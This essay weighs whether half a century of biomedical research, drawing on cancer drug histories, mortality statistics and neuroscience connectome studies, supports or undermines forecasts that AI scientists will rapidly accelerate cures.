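# Whether the history of biomedical research supports or undermines forecasts of AI research automation

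## What is the argument from biomedical history, and which forecasts does it test?

Biomedical researchers have spent half a century tracing diseases to genes, proteins and cells. Critics of AI forecasts say that cures, meaning lasting freedom from a disease without further treatment, have come far more slowly than this knowledge. They infer that something other than a lack of understanding held cures back, so machines that add to understanding will not bring cures quickly. This argument challenges forecasts of AI research automation, in which AI does the work of researchers. In medicine, that work would be done by AI scientists, systems that propose hypotheses, plan experiments and interpret results with little human help.

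The dispute intensified in November 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered its shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, *Can AI cure cancer?*, 2026). Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. Doctors and a biotech executive also objected, as did the head of the drug maker Eli Lilly, according to *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, added that cancer is more than one disease and will take more than a decade to eradicate.

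Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the Swiss drug maker Novartis, who sits on Anthropic's board, thinks AI companies are too optimistic about how much they can speed up drug development. 赵 (2026), in *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*, summarised what he told the Financial Times. In his view, technology companies think about disease as engineers, while doctors and drug makers know how little anyone understands about the body. He suggests we understand perhaps 5% of what goes on in it, though this is a rough estimate of something nobody could measure. He expects AI to shorten the development of a drug by four years, and thinks even that will take a decade to achieve. He said AI's contribution probably lies somewhere between the AI companies' hopes and his own industry's doubts.

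### The forecast

Amodei made his claim two years before the video, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can do anything a remote worker can do through a computer, and it can work on a task on its own for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots, laboratory equipment and people. Millions of copies run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

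He was more careful in the essay than in the video. He thought it possible to reduce both cancer deaths and new cases by 95% or more, but expected that some rare, difficult tumours might persist. He was hopeful about preventing Alzheimer's but warned that existing damage might be very hard to reverse. His timeline, however, has hardly changed. In 2024 he estimated that the whole programme was 7 to 12 years away on an aggressive timeline, or 2031 to 2036, and "less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036.

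The reasoning behind the forecast borrows an idea from economics. The marginal return to labour is the extra output that one more worker brings when everything else stays the same, and it can be close to nothing: an air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, that is, how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Where the returns are low, some other input is the bottleneck, the one whose scarcity sets the pace of the whole. He names five factors that can play this part:

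- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence would not help them much.
- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, so that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
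- Constraints from humans, such as legal requirements on clinical trials or people's unwillingness to change their habits.
- Physical laws, which no amount of intelligence can break.

In biology, he expects slow experiments, poor data and complexity to limit progress at first, and human constraints to limit it later, when trials on patients begin. He argues that most of these limits loosen over time as intelligence is used to work around them.

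The tenfold figure comes from Amodei's guess about the rate of discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. These discoveries are often tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. He stops short of predicting a hundredfold increase because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, animal experiments take months, and 100 years of progress in a single year would require many things to go right at the first attempt. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is a speed-up of a hundredfold or more. He therefore believes in a minimum delay but sees no firm ceiling on speed.

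The latency of research is the time one project takes from start to finish, and its throughput is the number of projects that succeed per year. More minds can raise throughput by running projects side by side, but a project that needs four one-year experiments in sequence still takes four years. This reasoning is not a calculation from data, and Amodei says that his list of expected cures rests on no rigorous method.

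### How a drug reaches patients

Ten times as many discoveries would bring ten times as many cures only if every step between discovery and patient could handle the increase. For a typical drug, the first step is choosing a target, the molecule, usually a protein, that the drug should act on. Researchers choose it using mechanistic knowledge, which is an account of which parts of a system cause an outcome and through which steps. In sickle cell anaemia, for example, a fault in one gene alters haemoglobin, the altered haemoglobin deforms red blood cells, and the deformed cells block small blood vessels, though few common diseases have such a short causal chain.

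Chemists then look for a compound that binds to the target and changes what it does. They rework the compound until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and does no obvious harm. They try it on cells in a dish and on animals, often mice or rats. If the results look good, the developer asks a regulator for permission to give it to people.

Drug trials in people run in three phases. Phase I tests safety and dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are usually tested in patients from the start. Phase II provides the first evidence of whether the drug works, in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase III randomly assigns hundreds or thousands of patients to receive either the new drug or a comparison, which is the standard treatment or a placebo. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence and approves or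 rejects the drug.

Narasimhan cites an average of 12 years for the whole path, with four years before the first human trial and eight for trials and review. About 8% of the candidates that enter human trials succeed. Novartis finds that AI saves the most time in the early stage, up to two of the four years. Narasimhan expects the average for the whole path to fall to eight years within a decade, and he hopes the success rate will rise to 12%. At least two of the four years saved would then have to come from trials and review, although he thinks tests on animals and then on people will remain unavoidable. Even if an AI found a finished candidate overnight, the path would still take eight years if nothing else changed.

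In August 2026 Transformer, an online publication about AI, reported the scientist Ruxandra Teslo's argument that raising the odds that a drug works does not speed up the trials needed to prove it. Finding out whether a cancer treatment keeps patients in remission for five years takes five years. Researchers can shorten the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for survival or another slow outcome. But they first have to show that the early measurement predicts the slow outcome, which requires data from trials that run at the old pace. Amodei replies that many trials are long because most drugs barely work, and that a very effective drug would show its effect sooner.

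### The counter-argument and its premises

The physician Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, uses the history of medicine to argue against the forecast. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) denies that a shortage of intelligence is the main barrier to new cancer therapies. She blames gaps in the data, the complexity of biology, regulation and bad incentives. By some estimates, she writes, medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and 73 days by 2020, yet cancer mortality did not change significantly and annual drug approvals did not greatly increase. When her father was diagnosed with the oesophageal cancer that killed him, she looked up the five-year survival rate and found it was 20%; fourteen years later she found it was 21.9%. She supports funding narrow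 AI tools for medicine, such as programs that predict whether a compound will be toxic.

Another of her arguments seems stronger than the one based on statistics about knowledge. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Javorsky said that medicine already has more scientists than it can supply with laboratory benches and funding for experiments. If so, a country of geniuses in a datacenter would have to wait behind those scientists for the same resources.

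Transformer reached a similar conclusion by considering the available data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a huge, clean archive of structures that biologists had measured over decades. No such archive exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Measuring what is in a tumour cell kills the cell, so researchers cannot follow it as it evolves. AI cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has yet fully recorded in a living body.

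Much of this agrees with Amodei's own list of limits. Both sides name slow experiments, missing data, complexity and regulation, and they differ over how much room these leave. Javorsky's history bears on exactly that, because it resembles an experiment in marginal returns: one input grew, and one can check whether the output grew with it. The pilots multiplied, the flights did not, so planes must have been short. Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

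1. Mechanistic knowledge of disease has grown greatly.
2. Cures have not grown in proportion.
3. So a lack of knowledge was not what limited cures.
4. AI scientists mainly add knowledge and cognitive labour, the thinking part of research, such as reading, designing experiments, coding and interpreting.
5. So AI scientists will not speed up cures much.

Knowledge has surely grown, but the estimate that it doubles every 73 days is poor evidence of this. At that rate it would grow 32-fold in a year, and oncologists did not understand tumours 32 times as well at the end of 2020 as at the start. At best, the estimate describes the volume of papers and data. Premise 1 requires growth in tested accounts of cause and effect, so it would be false if researchers had published many more papers without gaining many such accounts.

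The two sides contradict each other on the facts about cures. Javorsky sees little movement, while Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, which amounts to a third over 20 years, and that deaths from heart disease have fallen by more than half. Neither of them is counting cures. Death rates also fall when people stop smoking, and a patient who lives three more years with a tumour has benefited but has not been cured. Drug approvals are an odd measure too, since the total number of approved drugs grows even if the number approved each year stays the same. A steep rise in lasting, treatment-free survival in the diseases that scientists came to understand best would refute premise 2.

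The inference in premise 3 looks the most open to challenge. Narasimhan doubts the dates as much as Javorsky does, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks medicine is slow because people understand so little about the body, and he disagrees with the AI industry about how long it will take to fill that gap. If curing a complex disease requires understanding most of its mechanism, then a rise in understanding from 1% to 5% might yield almost nothing, while a rise from 5% to 50% might yield a great deal. Comparisons between diseases can test this. If cures tended to come soon after researchers found the mechanism, and rarely came where the mechanism was obscure or the accepted account was wrong, then lack of knowledge was limiting progress.

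Javorsky also conflates knowledge with intelligence when she calls the growth of medical knowledge an "intelligence explosion". Facts can go unused because nobody connects them. Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, which biologists had known about in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a gene editor.

Amodei rejects premise 4. He envisions a virtual biologist that runs experiments and invents instruments, and says the most common misconception about his view is that AI would only analyse data. The premise would be false if AI scientists made experiments much cheaper, faster or more representative of what happens in patients. But Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biological research.

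The conclusion would be wrong if drugs from AI scientists reached approval in far less than 12 years, or succeeded far more often than twice in 25 attempts. According to Transformer, no drug labelled an AI discovery was on the market in August 2026. This proves little so far, because an average project begun in 2020 would finish in 2032. The conclusion also depends on what counts as "much". If Narasimhan's hopes came true, latency would fall by a third and the number of successes from a given set of candidates would rise by half. Patients would notice that change, but it would be far smaller than a tenfold improvement.

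### AI in medicine and AI in AI research

The argument about cures concerns AI that does biomedical research. AI research automation can also mean AI that does AI research, by writing code, designing training runs and looking for better methods. Forecasters who expect AI to improve itself rapidly mean this second kind. The two are easy to confuse because the companies' plans connect them. According to Transformer, developers are racing to build self-improving models on the assumption that problems as hard as cancer need superintelligence. Under these plans, fast progress in AI research would come first and cures would follow.

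A reader can accept the whole argument about cures and still expect AI to speed up AI research, because experiments on software need no cell cultures or patients. Amodei, who once built probes for recording from neurons, says that artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than real ones. Narasimhan, one of the critics, says that people understand code and language far better than the body, so models learn and predict better in those areas. Javorsky, another critic, agreed in her interview that AI could massively accelerate physics and mathematics, where the basic rules are known. But AI research has scarce inputs of its own, above all computing power. To apply the lesson of medicine to AI research, one has to show that a shortage of computing power holds it back as the need for patients and years of follow-up holds back a drug trial.

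## What has cancer research achieved for patients?

Cancer is a good test of the premise that knowledge grew and cures did not, because in 1971 the United States set out to turn knowledge into cures, and officials set target dates. That December, President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the federal agency for cancer research, more money and independence. Campaigners for the law had advertised that a cure was close. Some members of Congress wanted cancer conquered by the country's 200th birthday in 1976.

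The death rate from cancer instead rose until 1991. In the 1980s the NCI adopted the goal of halving the death rate by 2000, but by then it had fallen by only a few per cent. In 2003 the NCI's director, Andrew von Eschenbach, set the goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015, but cancer killed almost 600,000 Americans that year. Politicians have since set more modest goals. With the Cancer Moonshot of 2016, Barack Obama's government hoped to make ten years of progress in five, and in 2022 Joe Biden called for a 50% cut in the death rate over 25 years, or about 2.7% a year.

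These were dismal forecasts. But patients can gain a great deal even when officials miss an absurd target. The gains from two famous discoveries about genes were very uneven.

### From a chromosome to imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML) is a cancer in which white blood cells multiply out of control. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford noticed an abnormally short chromosome in patients' cancer cells, and researchers named it the Philadelphia chromosome after the city where the two worked. Janet Rowley showed in 1973 that it forms when chromosomes 9 and 22 exchange pieces. In the 1980s several laboratories found that the exchange fuses two genes, BCR and ABL. The ABL protein is a kinase, an enzyme that activates other proteins by attaching a phosphate group to them. Normal ABL switches on and off, but the fused protein stays on, so the cell keeps dividing. In 1990 researchers put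 the fused gene into the bone marrow of mice, and the animals developed a similar leukaemia, strong evidence that the fusion causes the disease.

A kinase takes its phosphate from a small molecule, ATP, that fits into a pocket in the enzyme. Chemists at Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, made a compound that blocks this pocket in ABL and has little effect on most other kinases. The oncologist Brian Druker and his colleagues reported in 1996 that the compound killed leukaemia cells with the fusion and spared normal ones. Druker began testing it in patients in 1998. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took an adequate dose, and the FDA approved the drug, imatinib, in 2001. In the large trial that followed, 83% of the patients who started on imatinib were alive ten years later.

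Most of them are not strictly cured, because they still take the pill. When doctors stopped the drug in patients whose leukaemia had been almost undetectable for years, about half relapsed and had to restart it. The rest appear to be cured.

The whole process took 41 years, but only 11 of them came after the experiment in mice. For most of that time, nobody knew what the short chromosome did. So in CML, a lack of mechanistic knowledge did delay the treatment, contrary to the third premise of the argument from history.

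### Thirty-nine years for RAS

The first drug that directly blocks a RAS protein reached the market almost 40 years after researchers found a RAS mutation in a human cancer. In 1982 three American teams, one of them led by Robert Weinberg, found that a gene from a human bladder tumour differed from its normal version by a single letter of DNA. The gene belonged to the RAS family, whose proteins act as switches for cell growth. A RAS protein is on while it holds a molecule called GTP, and it turns off by breaking the GTP down. The mutation prevents this, so the protein stays on. RAS mutations occur in more than 90% of cases of the main form of pancreatic cancer, but the first direct RAS drug, sotorasib, was introduced in 2021 for lung cancer.

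Imatinib blocks a kinase by taking the place of ATP, but the same approach fails for RAS. RAS binds GTP roughly a million times more tightly than a kinase binds ATP, and cells contain plenty of GTP, so a drug has almost no chance of taking its place. The rest of the protein's surface is smooth, and chemists saw no obvious pocket where a drug could bind. RAS works only when a fatty tail anchors it to the cell membrane, so in the 1990s companies tried blocking the enzyme that attaches the tail. This shrank tumours in mice, but the drugs failed in patients because a second enzyme attached a similar tail to the most important form of RAS.

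In 2013 Kevan Shokat's laboratory in San Francisco tested several hundred small compounds against one RAS mutant, G12C. Some bound to the mutated spot and opened a pocket that nobody had seen before. The drug sotorasib uses that pocket. But G12C is rare in pancreatic tumours, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *FDA approves first RAS-targeted therapy for metastatic pancreatic cancer*.

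Daraxonrasib, made by Revolution Medicines, does not need such a pocket. It first binds to cyclophilin A, a common protein inside cells, and the pair then binds to active RAS and blocks its signals. Shubham Pant, an investigator on the drug's main trial, compared cyclophilin A to "molecular glue" in Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The drug works on many RAS mutants and on normal RAS.

In the phase III trial, O'Reilly, Wainberg and Wolpin (2026) and their co-workers randomly assigned 500 patients to receive daraxonrasib or chemotherapy. All had pancreatic cancer that had spread to distant organs and had grown despite earlier treatment. Median survival was 13.2 months with daraxonrasib and 6.7 months with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio was 0.40, so at any given time the risk of death was 60% lower with daraxonrasib. Among patients with the most common group of RAS mutations, tumours shrank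 substantially in 33.2% on daraxonrasib and 11.8% on chemotherapy. Serious side effects were frequent with both treatments, but only 1.2% of patients stopped taking daraxonrasib because of them, compared with 11.2% for chemotherapy.

The result is extraordinary for this disease, but it is not a cure. About 53% of patients on daraxonrasib were alive after a year, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib for Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), compared with 17–19% on chemotherapy. At a median follow-up of 8.5 months, 41.5% of the patients assigned to daraxonrasib had stopped taking it because their cancer had progressed.

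The trial also gives some support to Amodei's reply about slow trials, which is that a very effective drug shows its effect sooner. The investigators had planned for 314 deaths in the main group of patients, enough to detect a hazard ratio of 0.70. The real effect was so much larger that the first interim analysis, which required only 166 deaths, was enough to show it. The first patient enrolled in October 2024, and the FDA approved the drug in August 2026, 6.5 months before its review deadline. Few trials could match that pace, however. Half of the patients on chemotherapy died within seven months, and in a slower cancer even a very effective drug would take years to show longer survival.

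The long delay before the trial had little to do with patients, regulators or money for phase III. Chemists knew the target but not how to make a drug that acted on it. Better ideas might have helped, and so might more screening experiments, but it is hard to say how much each would have contributed. In 1982 scientists understood RAS only in the sense that they knew it was the broken part. They took three more decades to learn enough about its shape to design a drug.

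### Resistance and diversity

CML usually stays under control for years, while pancreatic cancer returns within months. Much of the difference comes from the number of faults in the cells. CML depends on a single fault in its early phase. Pancreatic tumours typically combine a RAS mutation with the loss of several genes that restrain growth, and a drug cannot block a missing protein.

The number of cells in a tumour also makes resistance likely. A tumour weighing about a gram contains roughly a billion cells. If one in ten million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug, a hundred resistant cells are present before the first dose. The drug kills the rest and the tumour seems to vanish, but the survivors restore it to its old size after about 23 doublings. If doctors add a second drug that cells can escape only through a different, equally rare mutation, one cell in 100 trillion should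 resist both, and the tumour probably contains none. In practice, though, one change often protects a cell against both drugs, and patients can seldom tolerate full doses of several drugs at once.

Tumours also differ from one patient to the next. *Analysis of 10,478 cancer genomes identifies candidate driver genes*, a study of British patients, found 330 genes whose mutations appear to drive cancers, 74 of which were not previously known to do so. A drug that targets one of these genes helps only patients whose tumours depend on that gene. Javorsky said in her interview with the Center for Humane Technology that research has kept uncovering more complexity in cancer rather than moving towards a simple, unifying account.

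### What tumour sequencing gave patients

Once sequencing became cheap, oncologists hoped to sequence each patient's tumour and choose a drug that targeted its mutations. Marquart, Chen and Prasad (2018), in *Estimation of the Percentage of US Patients With Cancer Who Benefit*, estimated how many Americans with advanced cancer this had helped. For each approved drug, they estimated the share of patients with the tumour type and mutation it treats, then multiplied that by the share of such patients whose tumours shrink on the drug. In 2006, 5.09% of patients were eligible for a drug aimed at a mutation in their tumour, and 0.70% would have responded. By 2018, 8.33% were eligible and 4.90% would have responded.

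These estimates are generous because they assume that every eligible patient gets tested and treated as soon as the FDA approves a drug. They also count tumor shrinkage as a benefit, though it was mostly temporary. For a slightly wider group of drugs chosen by genetic test, the median response lasted 29.5 months, which is valuable for someone with advanced cancer but far short of a cure.

*Updated estimates of eligibility for and response to genome-targeted oncology drugs* (Haslam et al., 2021) put eligibility at 13.60% and response at 7.04% in 2020. Its estimate of response in 2006 was 2.73%, almost four times the earlier estimate for that year, so the method is sensitive to its assumptions. The earlier estimates showed the benefit growing sevenfold in 12 years, while the updated ones showed it growing about 2.6 times in 14 years.

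Studies of patients who actually had their tumours sequenced give similar or lower figures. Marquart and colleagues cite a French trial, MOSCATO-1, that enrolled 1,035 patients. Doctors found a matching treatment for 199 of them, and tumours shrank in 22, or 2.1% of the total. *The patient journey and guideline-concordant care in colorectal cancer* reports a more recent pooled analysis of about 55,000 tumours. In that analysis, 15% of patients received a matched drug and 25% of those responded, so just under 4% of everyone tested responded.

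Some newer results look much better because they use a different measure. *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole genome sequencing* (2026), a Dutch study, found that sequencing a tumour's whole genome had "clinical consequences" for 41% of patients. These include a new treatment, a clearer diagnosis or the discovery of an inherited risk. Previously untreated patients who received a matched drug also lived longer than those who received other drugs. However, the study did not assign the drugs at random, and tumours with a druggable mutation may have a different outlook from those without one. Science Japan's *Real-world clinical utility of cancer genomic profiling tests confirmed* (2026) describes a Japanese study of more than 50,000 tumours that also found better outcomes but has the same weakness.

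Weinberg reviewed this history in the journal *Cell* in 2014, more than 30 years after his laboratory helped to find the RAS mutation. When he started, he wrote, cancer research had many observations but no explanation for them. The discovery of cancer genes then raised hopes for a simple explanation based on a handful of mutations. In his account, the field had returned to complexity by 2014, and laboratories were producing far more data than anyone could interpret.

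Weinberg saw decades of discoveries fail to produce the simple picture that researchers had expected. Critics of AI forecasts can cite him, but his complaint was that cancer research had plenty of facts and too little understanding. Making sense of existing data is about the most favourable problem for an AI scientist, provided that the data contain the answer.

### Cures that came by other routes

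The study of cancer genes contributed little to many of the clearest cures in cancer medicine. Chemotherapy began in 1942 with work on chemical weapons. Constantin (2018) recounts in *When Cancer Was Conquerable* that doctors first tried it on a patient within days of learning that it shrank tumours in mice.

Acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the most common childhood cancer, was almost always fatal in the 1940s. In 1948 Sidney Farber reported temporary remissions in 10 of 16 children given a drug that interferes with folic acid, a vitamin cells need to make DNA, but the leukaemia always came back. Over the next two decades doctors found several more drugs that each worked for a while, and they began to combine them, hoping that no cell would resist them all. They also treated the brain and spinal cord, where most drugs could not reach the leukaemia cells, and adjusted the doses and schedule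 over many trials. By around 1970 doctors at St. Jude hospital in Memphis were curing about half of their patients, and today about nine in ten children survive. Doctors reasoned about resistance and how cells copy DNA, but they did not know which mutations caused the disease.

Doctors now cure about 80% of men with metastatic testicular cancer with a few months of chemotherapy. Before 1974, the disease killed about nine in ten of them. The improvement began with an accidental discovery in the 1960s, when the physicist Barnett Rosenberg was studying the effect of electric fields on bacteria and saw that they stopped dividing. The cause was a platinum compound that had formed at his electrodes, and it became the drug cisplatin. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn added cisplatin to two older drugs for men whose testicular cancer had spread, and most of his patients recovered.

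Javorsky said in her interview that medicine has yet to cure any complex chronic disease. These two cancers are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless "complex" is defined to exclude diseases doctors can cure. They do support another part of her case. Progress came from running many experiments in quick succession, and it was limited more by a shortage of patients who could take part than by a shortage of brilliant theorists.

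Checkpoint drugs are better evidence that mechanistic knowledge helps patients, though this knowledge was about the immune system. T cells, which kill infected or abnormal cells, have surface proteins that stop them from attacking healthy tissue, and tumours can use these proteins to protect themselves. In the 1990s James Allison showed that blocking one of these proteins, CTLA-4, let mice reject tumours. The first drug based on this work reached patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, in 2011. In a later trial for advanced melanoma, 43% of the patients who received two checkpoint drugs together were alive after ten years, many of them without further treatment. Before 2011, most people with advanced melanoma died within a year.

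The same few checkpoint drugs work against many tumours, so they can help many more patients than drugs matched to a mutation. *Updated estimates of eligibility and response* calculates that 55.47% of Americans with advanced cancer were eligible for a checkpoint drug in 2023 and that 19.60% would respond, up from 0.14% in 2011. That is an upper bound, because some of these patients lack insurance or have other illnesses that rule the drugs out. It is still more than twice the share that Haslam and colleagues found for drugs matched to mutations.

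Mechanistic knowledge also made it possible to prevent most cases of cervical cancer. In 1983 Harald zur Hausen's group found a type of human papillomavirus (HPV) in cervical tumours, and later work showed that HPV causes nearly all cases. A vaccine followed in 2006. In England, cervical cancer was 87% rarer among women who were offered the vaccine at 12 or 13 than among earlier generations at the same age. Counting only cures would leave out this achievement.

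### Have deaths from cancer barely moved?

The US death rate from cancer fell 34% from its peak in 1991 to 2023, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). The society calculates that 4.8 million fewer people died of cancer than if the rate had stayed at its peak. Measured from 1971, when the rate was lower, the fall is about 27%. These figures contradict *The Roadmap Forward*, Javorsky's companion piece to her essay, which states that "mortality rates have barely budged" since the moonshots of Nixon and Obama.

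Her impression is easy to understand. The number of deaths keeps growing, from about 565,000 in 2006 to a projected 626,000 in 2026, because the population is larger and older. Heart disease makes a humbling comparison, as its death rate fell by about two-thirds over roughly the same half-century. Her own example, survival in oesophageal cancer, did hardly change. But it is an unlucky choice if it has to stand for cancer as a whole. *Cancer statistics, 2026*, the society's annual report, gives the share of patients who survive five years, relative to people of the same age in the general population:

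| Cancer | Mid-1990s | 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63% | 70% |
| All cancers, metastatic | 17% | 35% |
| Myeloma | 32% | 62% |
| Liver | 7% | 22% |
| Melanoma, metastatic | 16% | 35% |
| Lung, spread to nearby tissue | 20% | 37% |
| Lung, metastatic | 2% | 10% |

Survival rates can mislead, however. *Cancer Progress* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of an untreatable cancer that always kills after ten years. If doctors start finding it in year two instead of year seven, the five-year survival rate rises from zero to 100%, though nobody lives longer. Comparing patients at the same stage removes part of this distortion but can introduce another, because better scans move people with tiny, distant tumours into the metastatic group and raise its average survival. Death rates avoid both distortions, and they have fallen too.

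The American Cancer Society attributes the fall in cancer mortality to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Goddard and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed in *JAMA Oncology* in 2024, using models of five common cancers (breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate). They estimated that 5.9 million Americans avoided death from one of these cancers between 1975 and 2020. The decline in smoking accounts for a little over half of the avoided deaths, screening for a bit less than a quarter and treatment for about a fifth. Treatment accounts for most of the avoided deaths from breast cancer and almost none of those from lung cancer. The study did not include leukaemia, testicular cancer or melanoma, where drugs made the greatest difference, so treatment's share is probably higher for cancer as a whole.

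Treatment has mattered more in recent years. Among American men, the death rate from lung cancer fell by 2.33% a year from 1999 to 2011 and by 4.37% a year from 2012 to 2024, according to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*. Howlader and colleagues found in 2020 that deaths from the main type of lung cancer were falling about twice as fast as new cases. A drop in smoking would reduce both, so the faster fall in deaths suggests that the new drugs helped. By contrast, the yearly decline in the death rate from colorectal cancer among men slowed from 2.74% to 1.17%.

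*The Roadmap Forward* is wrong that the cancer death rate is stuck, but a narrower claim holds up fairly well. Drug research has produced a modest part of the fall in deaths, and doctors still rarely cure a common solid tumour once it has spread. *The Roadmap Forward* itself recommends less smoking and more screening, the two measures that did most to lower the death rate.

### A century of progress in ten years

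Amodei's figure of 2% a year is somewhat high. He infers from it that human scientists are already on track to eliminate most cancer this century, but a fall of 34% in 32 years is 1.3% a year. The figures in *Evolution of birth-cohort patterns in lifestyle-associated cancer mortality across high-income countries* work out to about 1.7% a year between 2000 and 2020, and the United States did better than the other seven countries compared. In Europe, *Cancer mortality in Europe in 2020* found average declines over three decades of 1.3% a year in men and 0.8% in women.

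If Amodei is right that the cancer death rate falls by 2% a year, the share that remains after *n* years is 0.98 to the power *n*. Fifty years of progress would cut the death rate by about 64%, and a hundred years would cut it by about 87%. If AI compressed that century into ten years, cancer would still kill about 83,000 Americans a year at today's population and age structure. The 95% cut that Amodei considers possible would take 148 years of progress at 2% a year. At 1.3% a year, the cut would be 48% after 50 years and 73% after 100, and reaching 95% would take about 230 years.

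Much of the historical decline came from people giving up cigarettes, a gain that AI scientists cannot repeat, so the part of the trend that they could speed up is smaller than 2% a year. But the rate of decline isn't fixed. Amodei predicts a faster rate of discoveries, and a single discovery that works across many cancers, as checkpoint drugs do, could make deaths fall much faster. Cutting deaths by 95% in ten years would require a fall of 26% every year. By comparison, when checkpoint and targeted drugs transformed the treatment of melanoma, the death rate from it among white Americans fell by 18% between 2013 and 2016, or about 6% a year.

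## What has neuroscience achieved for patients?

Neuroscience looks like a stronger case for the critics than cancer research. Scientists have mapped the connections in the whole nervous systems of a worm and a fly, and can record from tens of thousands of brain cells at once. Yet doctors cannot cure Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia or depression, and most psychiatric drugs work in much the same way as drugs from the 1950s. How far this supports the critics depends on whether maps and recordings amount to mechanistic knowledge of disease.

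### From one nerve fibre to whole brains

In 1952 the British physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained how a nerve cell fires. A nerve impulse is a brief reversal of the voltage across the cell's membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley measured the electric currents in a giant nerve fibre from a squid and described them with equations of this form:

C × dV/dt = I − (sodium current + potassium current + leak current)

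sodium current = G × m³ × h × (V − E)

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is any current the experimenter adds. G is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium, and E is the voltage at which sodium stops flowing. Both m and h range from 0 to 1. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly and lets sodium in, which pushes the voltage up further. Meanwhile, h falls more slowly and shuts the flow off. The potassium current has the same form, with the slower n⁴ in place of m³h, and it brings the voltage back down. The equations reproduced the impulse accurately, but *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* reports that the two men never referred to ion channels, the proteins that let the ions through.

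Knowing how one cell fires is not enough to predict what a network of cells will do. Many neuroscientists hoped that a connectome, a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system, would help. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published one for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. It has only 302 neurons, which are the same from one worm to the next, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), which presented a more complete version of the diagram. Yet Emmons (2024) acknowledged in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the functions of many of these neurons are still unknown, which suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to explain even this small nervous system.

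Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the wiring diagram predicts the worm's neural activity (*Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, 2022). They switched on single neurons with light in 113 worms and measured how the other neurons in the head responded, covering 23,427 pairs of neurons. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. The simulation did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. When they let a computer choose the most favourable strength and sign for every connection, the match improved but stayed poor.

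This is partly because neurons also signal to cells they aren't connected to, by releasing molecules that drift to them. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release these molecules normally, and the diagram predicted the results somewhat better. An electron microscope also cannot show how strong a connection is, and it cannot always show whether the connection excites or inhibits the next cell. Both can change with the animal's state.

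Larger maps have followed quickly. In October 2024 a consortium published *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, a map of a fruit fly's brain, which has more than 100,000 neurons. In April 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* combined the wiring of a tiny piece of mouse brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses (the junctions between neurons), with recordings of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the fly's nerve cord, its equivalent of a spinal cord. Wei-Chung Allen Lee, one of the leaders, said the map had shown that "most of our hypotheses are too simple", according to Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026). The largest map by number of neurons, published in September 2026, covers a male fly, with 166,000 neurons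 and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, expect to map a whole zebrafish brain next but consider a model of the human brain's 86 billion neurons out of reach.

The fly maps have been more useful than the worm's history would suggest. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the female fly's wiring inside a simulated body, without training on any task. The simulated fly walked around obstacles and reached 95% of the odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached 18%. So the wiring holds information about behaviour, though the researchers themselves wrote the rules that convert the activity of certain neurons into steps and turns.

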